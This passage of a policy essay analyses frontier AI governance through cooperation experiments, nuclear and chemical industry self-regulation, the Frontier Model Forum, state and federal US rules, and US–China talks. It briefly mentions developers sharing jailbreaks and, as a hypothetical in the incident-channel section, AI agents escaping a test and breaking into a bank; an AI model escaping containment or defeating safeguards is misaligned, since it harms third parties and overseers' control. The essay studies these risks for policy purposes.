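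This outcome was worse, but cooperation hardly collapsed. Dannenberg and colleagues calculated that a group would maximise its expected earnings by paying €100, because guaranteeing safety would have taken all the players' money. On average, the groups paid about that much and still faced a more than 50% chance of disaster. Groups did particularly badly when they did not know the probabilities either, though *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that some other studies found no significant difference between known and unknown probabilities.

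Older experiments also had mixed results. Barrett and Dannenberg reviewed them and found that greater uncertainty about the threshold usually reduced contributions only when the increase was large. In one experiment, uncertainty raised contributions when the average threshold was low.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested, with 40 groups of six, whether a warning partway through could help a group that starts out uncertain avoid disaster. Some groups began knowing only that the threshold was between $0 and $240, and learned halfway through that the range was narrower.

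| What the groups knew | Average group contribution | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0–$240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0–$240, then $84–$156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0–$240, then $108–$132 | $124 | 61% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but the improvement from 42% to 61% could be chance, since there were only ten groups of each kind. A vague warning did not improve the odds. This is discouraging for AI, where a near miss may show that a danger exists without showing how close it is.

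### How developers differ from the students

The students knew the rules of the game, shared the loss equally and accepted that the danger was real. Developers disagree about all three.

AI developers do not know the range in which a threshold might lie, or even whether there is one. The danger may rise gradually as models improve. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues found in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (2016) that the shape of such a rise can strongly affect whether cooperation is feasible. Safety work also has no common unit, so a developer cannot easily tell whether its rivals have done their share.

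Developers also don't bear the whole loss. In the earlier example, a catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion and each developer $1 trillion. A selfish developer would pay $1 billion for a precaution only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, but the precaution would be worth the money to the world if it lowered the chance by just 0.001 points. When the threshold is very uncertain, many useful precautions will probably lower the chance by an amount between those two figures.

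Disagreement about whether the danger is real has a similar effect. In the game with a known threshold of 150, contributing costs a player €5.25, which is 35% of the €15 he could lose. If he expects the others to contribute, he should contribute too as long as he thinks there is at least a 35% chance that the loss is real. In the 145–155 game he needs to be at least 63% sure. Uncertainty about the size of a disaster is therefore harmless only if everyone still expects it to be bad enough to justify contributing. A chief executive who thinks catastrophe is science fiction does not expect this, and in the 2012 experiment a single player who gave much less than he had pledged was enough to make a group fail.

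### Small groups and a register of plans

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) uses a game of this type to study whether AI researchers would follow voluntary ethics guidelines. In the model, a population of 100 divides into groups of up to 20. Those who follow the guidelines give something up, and if too few in a group do so, everyone in it may suffer a loss. People tend to copy those who are doing better. Cooperation spreads more easily when it requires little sacrifice, when people think failure is likely and serious, and when groups are small.

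Small groups help because each member's choice is more likely to decide the outcome. Suppose a group needs at least half its members to cooperate. If every other member has a 50% chance of cooperating, one member's choice decides the outcome 37.5% of the time in a group of five and 17.6% of the time in a group of 20.

LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommended agreements among small, independent groups, each covering a few modest rules. This suits research ethics, where one laboratory can fail without ruining the others, but it is less suitable for catastrophic risk, because one group's disaster would also harm developers in more careful groups. They also suggested that overstating the consequences of failure may do less harm than understating them. That seems unwise for AI, since developers who caught somebody exaggerating would have a reason to ignore the next warning. Their model also fixes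 the share of cooperators needed for safety, so it doesn't address uncertainty about the threshold, which did the most to undermine cooperation in laboratory experiments.

Mengesha drew on the 2014 experiment to argue that frontier AI has a "coordination gap". Mengesha argues that developers focus on preventing disasters and neglect joint planning for when prevention fails, because each would pay for preparations that mostly benefit others. Mengesha's proposed register of emergency plans would let each organisation see how the others intend to respond.

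Mengesha cites the experiments as evidence that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain, but they showed this only for the location. Mengesha also attributes the collapse to players' doubts about what others will do. Those doubts matter, but when the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, a selfish player would hold back even if he knew that everyone else would contribute. A register can therefore remove a developer's doubts about other developers' plans without making it in that developer's interest to carry out its own.

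Part of Mengesha's proposal could give organisations a reason to keep their pledges. They might post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act when their declared trigger occurred. In the chip game, players who lost more than 95 cents for each chip they pledged but didn't contribute would have been better off keeping their pledges, whatever the others did. Developers might respond by pledging less, so Mengesha would also reward better plans with, for example, lighter regulation or access to public computing power. An independent panel would choose the scenarios. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might still file impressive plans that they could not or would not carry out.

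### Could an agreed line replace the real one?

Many frontier safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but each company chooses its own. Developers could agree on a common threshold, such as a model's ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and promise not to pass it without specified safeguards. They would then have a known limit, even though nobody knows at what point catastrophe becomes likely.

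The climate negotiations suggest that agreeing on a threshold is not enough to make countries cooperate. In 2009, governments agreed in the Copenhagen Accord that warming should stay below 2°C, then pledged cuts that Barrett and Dannenberg thought virtually certain to miss that target. In the laboratory, groups that fell short of a known threshold suffered an immediate loss, whereas a country that helps push warming past 2°C, or a developer that passes an agreed capability threshold, may suffer none.

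Crossing an agreed line must therefore carry its own penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg recommended trade restrictions like those of the Montreal Protocol. An AI developer that crossed the line without the safeguards might lose access to new chips or major markets. If the loss were certain and larger than the gain from crossing, even a developer that did not believe in the danger would have reason to stop.

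Developers would also have to know whether they had crossed the agreed limit, because an imprecise test would bring back the uncertainty that the agreement was meant to remove. METR's estimate of one model's time horizon ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a limit of 20 hours would have been almost useless.

Even a precise and well-enforced line could be too lax, in which case every developer may keep the agreement and still help cause a catastrophe. People seem inclined to make this mistake. In the game with the precise warning, the groups proposed to pay about $120, which would leave a 50% chance of disaster, although $132 would remove the risk. If each player had paid $22 instead of $20, each would have kept $18 for certain instead of $11 on average, but only two of the ten groups paid enough.

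If the agreed line is too strict, people wait longer for useful products, and developers have more reason to leave the agreement. A developer that crossed the line without causing harm would probably cite this as proof that the line was unnecessary, although a few safe crossings would be weak evidence about a rare disaster.

Since delay is easier to reverse than catastrophe, the first line should be at the cautious end of what experts consider plausible. Earlier checkpoints might help developers keep to it. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which adding a target halfway through the game modestly improved groups' chances of reaching the final target. The agreement would also need a way to move the line as evidence improved. People who bear the risk should have to approve any relaxation, because developers would gain from it even if it were a mistake.

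## What does self-regulation in nuclear power and chemicals show?

If AI developers agreed on a limit, somebody would have to check that they all kept to it. The American nuclear and chemical industries each created an organisation to police themselves after a disaster, with quite different results. In some ways, these industries resemble frontier AI more than fisheries do. Large companies do most of the work, the hazards are technical, and the companies' own engineers understand them much better than the public does. An accident at one company can also harm all the others, however careful they have been.

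### Is an industry's reputation a commons?

The management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett argued in 2002 that companies in the same industry share a "reputation commons". When outsiders can't tell careful companies from careless ones, a mistake by one changes what people think of them all. News of contaminated spinach, for instance, once hurt sales of all salad products, even from companies whose spinach was clean.

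Reputation only partly fits the definition of a common-pool resource. It is hard to keep a company from sharing its industry's reputation, good or bad, but a company that wins customers because people trust the industry leaves just as much trust for its competitors. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, accept that companies can damage this kind of commons but cannot deplete it as boats deplete a fishery.

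Companies can, however, use up the public's patience. Barnett and King studied 92 accidents that injured or killed people in the American chemical industry between 1980 and 2000, and measured how other chemical companies' share prices moved over the next five days. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. In the five years after it, an average accident cost them about 1.1%. The 0.3% is a rough figure, because only about 4% of the observations came from before Bhopal. One company's disaster had made the public less tolerant of mistakes by the others, which is a form of subtractability.

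*Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* argues that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" public good, meaning that it depends on the worst performer. If so, the most careful company can protect its reputation better by helping the least careful one improve than by improving further itself.

A shared reputation could give AI developers a reason to monitor one another, which they otherwise largely lack. Suppose an accident at one developer cost each of its rivals the same 1.1% of its value. A rival worth $1 trillion would lose $11 billion, so inspections that prevented one such accident every ten years would be worth about $1.1 billion a year to that rival. This estimate may be too high, since some customers would switch from the company that had the accident to its rivals. A more serious problem is that an industry can also protect its reputation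 by hiding dangers, because reputation depends on what the public notices.

### Inspectors from the plant next door

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident turned many people against nuclear power, and electricity companies that had nothing to do with it lost value. Before the end of the year, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though no law required them to. Its founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", and Joseph Rees titled his study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) after this idea.

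INPO sends teams of experienced engineers to every American nuclear plant, usually about every two years. It has 300 staff and about 60 more people on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). The inspectors watch operators at work, interview managers and grade the plant. INPO's head then reads out the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, so those whose plants did badly face peers who know that these plants endanger their own.

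Like the syndics of Valencia, INPO's inspectors understand the work and answer to people whom an accident would hurt. INPO's members elect its board, which consists mostly of their own chief executives, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's nuclear safety regulator.)

Insurance adds to the pressure. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all reactor operators must contribute if an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's insurance covers. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, thinks a plant could hardly get insurance without joining INPO. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that insurers also consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

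Besides embarrassment and insurance, INPO relies on the NRC, which can fine operators and close their plants. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that INPO twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Together, INPO's private grades and the NRC's power to close plants resemble an enforcement pyramid.

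The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the top of the pyramid matters. INPO criticised the plant's managers for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that the company's whole culture had to change, and the chairman and president soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the regulator acted.

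The public sees very little of INPO's inspections. INPO keeps its grades confidential so that operators will be candid, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a campaigning group. This secrecy may be reasonable if the NRC can see whatever it needs. If AI developers had a similar arrangement without a strong regulator, nobody outside the industry would know whether the inspections were any good.

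### Did INPO make reactors safer?

No American reactor has melted down since 1979. About 100 reactors over 46 years is roughly 4,600 reactor-years, which by the earlier formula for a clean record rules out a meltdown rate above about 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year. That is much better evidence than AI developers have, but it doesn't show that INPO made the difference. American reactors had run for about 450 reactor-years before Three Mile Island. Even if the true rate was only 1 in 9,000 per reactor-year, there was a 5% chance of at least one meltdown in that time, so the earlier reactors may have been almost as safe and the accident bad luck.

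Smaller failures are more informative because there are more of them. Camacho describes 1998 research at MIT that found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s.

We can't credit all of this to INPO. Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members in the US. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and stronger companies bought some of the weaker plants. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so operators had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns even without INPO.

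INPO's inspections have also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick. The damage had developed over years without INPO or the NRC noticing. Still, Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that INPO's reviews are far more intrusive than the NRC's own. INPO probably made American reactors safer, but nobody can say by how much.

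### Responsible Care and its missing penalties

The chemical industry's programme was much weaker. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, launched Responsible Care in response to falling public trust. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. According to Nash, trade associations have adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public or the government distrusts or thinks inherently unsafe.

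Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste without saying how large, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association required no outside checks. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the rules, but had never done so at the time of King and Lenox's study.

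King and Lenox tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other companies. They used official reports covering 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants, which belonged to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared the total with what they would expect from the plant's size and line of business.

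Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Members improved more slowly than non-members after joining. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that estimate depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

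Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the same years, and companies outside the programme improved at least as fast as its members. Without that comparison, a trade association could have cited its members' falling emissions as proof that the programme worked.

In two 2013 studies, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that Responsible Care raised toxic air pollution from members' plants by about 16% but cut their accidents by about two-thirds. If both estimates are right, a likely explanation is that accidents make the news and most emissions do not. Self-regulation by AI developers might similarly do more to prevent embarrassing failures than to reduce a hidden risk of catastrophe.

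The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. In Barnett and King's study, an accident at one company caused a 1.1% loss at others before Responsible Care began, but a negligible loss afterwards. This improvement appeared when the accident was at a member's plant, and it benefited both members and non-members. Barnett and King suggest that it came from communication, since companies had given thousands of plant tours and the association had spent millions of dollars on advertising. Other changes in the 1990s may also have contributed. But if Barnett and King are right, a programme can calm the public without making its members any cleaner. For AI, that could be worse than having no programme, because public alarm is one of the few pressures on developers to be careful.

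### What outside certification changed

By 2002 the association had replaced its codes with a new management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It later required members to hire independent auditors to certify their management systems. Barnett and King report that new leaders also disciplined some members for lax behaviour. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report credited his research with Lenox for directly helping to improve the programme.

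Certification makes it harder for a company to join a self-regulation program and do nothing. But an auditor who certifies a management system checks whether the company has procedures and follows them, not whether its emissions have fallen, so a company with an easy target could pass. For the same reason, auditors of an AI developer should examine its models as well as its paperwork.

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company but have no stake in protecting it. A trade association is usually well informed, but it isn't an outsider. Antitrust law also limits its power to punish members, and restricts what competing AI developers can agree to.

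### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its executive director told Congress in June 2026 that it had six members, the four founders plus Amazon and Meta (Meserole, 2026). xAI and the Chinese developers were not members.

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in their models, such as ways around the safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal a model; and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes the agreement and mentions no inspections, ratings or penalties. According to its *Progress Update*, members have since exchanged collections of "jailbreaks" (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and improved safety procedures.

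| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Every American utility with a nuclear plant | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 chemical companies | Six AI developers |
| What they share | Operating data and lessons from failures | Advice on good practice | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous abilities |
| Inspection | Regular visits by experienced engineers | None required | None announced |
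| Ratings | Grades read out to chief executives | Companies assess themselves | None announced |
| Strongest penalty | Referral to a regulator that can close the plant | Expulsion, which nobody had suffered | None announced |

The Frontier Model Forum is therefore closer to early Responsible Care than to INPO, but it requires less of its members than either and does not claim otherwise. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes sharing information from reporting incidents and warns that confusing the two produces mechanisms that do neither job well.

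Sharing information about jailbreaks is also easy to sustain, because each company can fix its own model and loses little by helping the others. Some of the members' sharing has a commercial motive. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have used the Forum to exchange information about rivals that copy their models through distillation, as City AM reports in *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*.

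The nearest thing to a peer inspection happened outside the Forum. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models and published the results (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025). Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse (The Decoder, *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*). The public learned more from this than it does from an INPO visit. But neither company saw the other's unreleased models or how it guarded them, and neither could make the other fix anything.

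### A stronger body, without the gorilla

In September 2026, The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. It would set standards for pre-release model testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Its enforcement powers were still unknown. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order to provide it did not get enough support within the administration.

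The companies modelled their body on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. This is a promising choice, but FINRA's strength comes largely from the state. The law requires most brokers to join, so expulsion can end a broker's business, and a federal agency supervises FINRA itself. A voluntary body for AI would have neither compulsory membership nor a government supervisor. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, its first assessments would probably not cover Meta and many makers of open models, though later ones might if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry also feared that the body would become a barrier to competitors. A law could address both problems by requiring every frontier developer to join and giving a public agency the power to overrule the body's decisions.

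### The joint statement on cryptography

Developers have shown that they can coordinate restraint when it is in their interest. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first and consulted it about what to disclose. They withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries, restricted access to the findings, and promised stronger safeguards against models helping people develop similar attacks. Both also moved up the date for switching their own systems to newer cryptographic standards, which these weaknesses do not affect, to the first half of 2027.

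Withholding the result took restraint, since publishing it would have brought either company prestige. Both had to hold back, because publication by one would have made the other's silence pointless. But the companies had unusually strong reasons to agree. Both depend on the cryptography they would have exposed, and neither had to give up a product or stop developing its models. The government was also closely involved. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and officials coordinated their announcements after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

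The secret may not last, either. The companies acknowledged that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research, so their silence gives defenders some time to prepare but cannot stop a developer elsewhere from finding the same weaknesses. The episode is some evidence that rivals can agree on how to handle a dangerous discovery, but much weaker evidence that they would agree to delay a profitable model.

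### Why nuclear power had it easier

When INPO began, most American nuclear utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so they weren't competing for customers. State regulators set their prices and usually let them recover their costs. A utility could spend more on safety without losing customers to a less careful one, and it could lend an engineer to inspect another company's plant without giving away valuable secrets. An AI developer would be unwilling to let a competitor's engineers read its training methods. Independent evaluators can reduce this problem, but they don't lose business when an inspection misses something.

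Nuclear technology was also fairly stable. Most American reactors use one of two water-cooled designs and have run for decades, so a lesson about a faulty valve at one plant could help dozens of others for years. AI developers replace their leading models within months. Even INPO is struggling now that new companies are designing different kinds of reactors. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to another company said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

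Safety and profit also coincided more closely in nuclear power than they do in AI. Good maintenance prevents both meltdowns and expensive shutdowns. Some AI precautions are also good for business, since customers want models that stay within their instructions. But a developer that skips testing whether its model can help someone build biological weapons saves money and may never see a difference in sales.

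The utilities were also lucky that their warning, Three Mile Island, ruined a reactor and frightened the whole industry without causing mass death. The break-in at Hugging Face may have served as a similar warning for AI, but the first serious accident with a more capable model may not be small enough to learn from. Like liability and fines, the fear of losing the public's trust does not deter companies from risking a disaster that would destroy them anyway.

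Finally, the NRC could close a plant under powers that operators had known about for years. No American regulator has a comparable, settled power over the training of AI models. The nuclear industry may soon provide evidence of how much this matters, because the NRC is cutting back its oversight at the White House's direction. Nieh has defended a plan for fewer plant inspections by citing the strength of the industry's safety culture. If that culture depends partly on the threat of a strict regulator, fewer inspections could weaken it.

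## Can local, national and international rules be nested to match a global risk?

American nuclear plants have several layers of oversight. INPO's engineers grade them, the NRC can close them, and the White House can strengthen or weaken the NRC. Ostrom called such arrangements nested enterprises. This principle had the weakest support in the review of local cases, but it matters more for AI than for a village pasture because an AI catastrophe could cross every border.

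### Nine irrigation societies and one dam

Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* describes nine irrigation societies, called zanjeras, on the Bacarra-Vintar River in the northern Philippines. All nine depend on one dam, about 100 metres long and made of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock. In some years floods destroy it three or four times. No zanjera could keep rebuilding it alone, so they formed a federation that collects labour and materials from each of them. Each zanjera still looks after its own canals and settles quarrels among its own members.

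Everyone who loses water when the dam breaks belongs to one of the federation's nine societies. No equivalent body includes everyone at risk from frontier AI. A few managers can decide to start a training run, while a catastrophe could kill people in every country. Suppose three of the five developers in the earlier example are American and two are Chinese. Even if US law removed all the risk from the three American developers, the total annual risk would fall only from 4.9% to 2.0%.

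### The layers in December 2026

| Layer | Main powers | Can it stop a dangerous project? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety frameworks | Managers set their own tests and limits | Yes, but only the developer's own |
| American states | Require documents and incident reports; seek fines | Only by persuading a court |
| US federal government | Controls chip exports; has ordered limits on who may use a model | It has halted sales, but has no settled power over training |
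| European Union | Demands documents, tests models, imposes fines, restricts sales | It can stop sales in Europe, but not training elsewhere |
| China | Assesses and registers public AI services; has wide informal power over companies | Yes, within China |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Shares testing methods | No |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Reports and discussion | No |

China's written AI rules cover less than its government can control. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment, much of it about forbidden political content, and register with the internet regulator. These rules do not cover models that a company only develops or uses internally. But officials can stop a company without a special law, as in 2020, when they halted a huge share sale by the finance company Ant Group two days before trading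 was due to start.

The international network of AI safety institutes began in 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China. Its members have tested models together to compare their methods. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the network could eventually help governments assess whether agreed safeguards are working. The network could not do this for an agreement with China unless China joined or accepted its methods.

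In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue where governments discuss it. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence on AI each year, but they may not prescribe policies, and military AI is outside their remit. Agreement among scientists helped the ozone negotiators, so the panel could be useful even though it has no powers and so cannot halt AI development.

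In the zanjeras, which are irrigation communities in the Philippines, the top layer of organization does work that no lower layer could do. In AI, managers, courts and national governments can stop a training run, but international bodies can only advise.

### Washington and the states

Under Ostrom's seventh principle, outside governments let the users of a resource make their own rules. American states are defending a similar right against the federal government. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. That December, President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

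According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts to override state laws in the following year were this order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute. A federal statute can override state law, but a president cannot repeal a state law by order, as the privacy group EPIC has argued at each step. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states had increased their regulation of AI by June 2026.

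In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have also tried to write an AI statute. Their June draft proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four colleagues (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

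The bill would give the federal layer a power it now lacks. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), a cabinet secretary could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Disobeying the order would cost a developer up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime. The developer in the earlier example saved $500 million by skipping a safeguard. At the maximum rate, a single continuing violation would cost it that much in 50 days.

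The word "imminent" could weaken this power, because the best time to act may come before the law allows it. A developer that trains a dangerous model behind poor security may still be a year away from any disaster, and the secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing.

The July bill would also have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. There is a reasonable case for one national rule, since states have no access to classified intelligence about biological weapons, and a company that must satisfy fifty regulators has fewer people left for safety work. In June, OpenAI proposed a similar arrangement called "reverse federalism", in which states try out rules and Congress then adopts the best ones and overrides state laws on the same risks.

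In OpenAI's version, a federal body would test the most capable models before release, but it could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests ran late. The plan would leave each release decision to the company that profits from it and prevent states from setting stricter rules, although OpenAI also wrote that no single company should decide the pace of AI.

A second regulator can catch what the first one misses. Suppose a federal regulator would overlook one dangerous project in five, and a state regulator would independently overlook one in five. Both would overlook only one in 25. The benefit is smaller if the two regulators rely on the same evaluators, and it disappears if the state regulator cannot act on what it finds.

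According to Broadband Breakfast, in November Trahan proposed a compromise called "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. This fits the problem better than a uniform limit, because a lax state endangers people in other states while a strict one mostly makes them safer. But somebody has to decide which law is more protective, which can be unclear. For example, a state law that made developers publish every dangerous test result would inform the public but also help criminals.

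### Disputes that outlast the models

Valencia's water court decides a case as soon as it has heard it. Disputes about AI rules go to ordinary courts, which may take years, while developers replace their models within months. Slow courts also favor whichever side can wait longer. After Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled on whether it was valid. Colorado may have had other reasons for the change. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements.

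The FRONTIER Act would give a developer a fast hearing, then an appeal to a single trial court. A similar procedure could settle smaller technical disputes, such as the one about which safeguards OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. A standing panel of engineers could decide within days, and the stricter reading could apply until then, because a developer can easily recover from a week's delay. But no body could hear a dispute between the United States and China the way the zanjeras' federation can hear one between two of its societies.

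### Chinese views of a slowdown

In a September essay, Amodei called for slower AI development and tighter controls on chip sales to China. China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as "fearmongering", and the state newspaper *Global Times* called it a "Cold War script". In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found that officials responding to the essay mostly attacked what it said about China and said little about slowing down.

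Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism than rejection outside government. Many doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. Some influential members of China's AI policy community said in conversation that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response. Private remarks to foreign researchers are weak evidence of what a government will do, but they are evidence against the claim that nobody in China would discuss the idea.

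Public statements about AI in China differ in emphasis. When President Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen in November, he said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). On 2 December, Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026). Gao wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding it back.

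Both statements fit a longer pattern. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes control and growth as competing aims of Chinese AI policy since 2017, whose balance shifts as leaders reassess China's technological and economic position. If Chinese leaders favour growth when they feel behind, American chip controls may make them less willing to slow down. The controls may also lengthen the American lead, which would let American developers slow down more safely. It is unclear which effect is larger.

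American leaders also cite China as a reason not to slow down. According to Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Each country can therefore justify refusing to slow down by pointing to the other's refusal.

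### What the two governments have agreed

The Shenzhen meeting was the third between Trump and Xi in 2026, after Beijing in May and Washington in September. In Washington they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

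An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American developer's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might think the US government had attacked. A quick call from Washington could help, but only if someone with authority answered and believed the explanation. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

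At Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on AI safety, while Trump opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement could reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it does not limit which AI models companies train.

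That same week, the American government tightened its chip controls again, including on data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Ng (2026) writes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They have begun to build a top layer of governance for warnings and discussion, but they haven't agreed on anything that would stop a dangerous project.

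### Are states like villagers?

The lack of a world government does not by itself rule out cooperation between states. Keohane and Ostrom (1995), in *Local commons and global interdependence*, compared states with the users of small local resources. States have no higher authority to enforce their agreements, and Keohane and Ostrom noted that villagers far from the nearest officials may have no such help either. Some villagers still made agreements that lasted, so states might be able to do the same.

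The analogy is encouraging on the number of parties. Two governments have authority over nearly all the leading developers, and they bear much more of the potential loss than the developers do. In the earlier example, halving one developer's risk was worth $480 billion a year to the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output and China about a sixth, so their combined share of that benefit is about $200 billion a year, compared with $24 billion for all five developers together. Precautions costing nearly $200 billion a year would therefore be worthwhile for the two countries together, although neither would take them alone.

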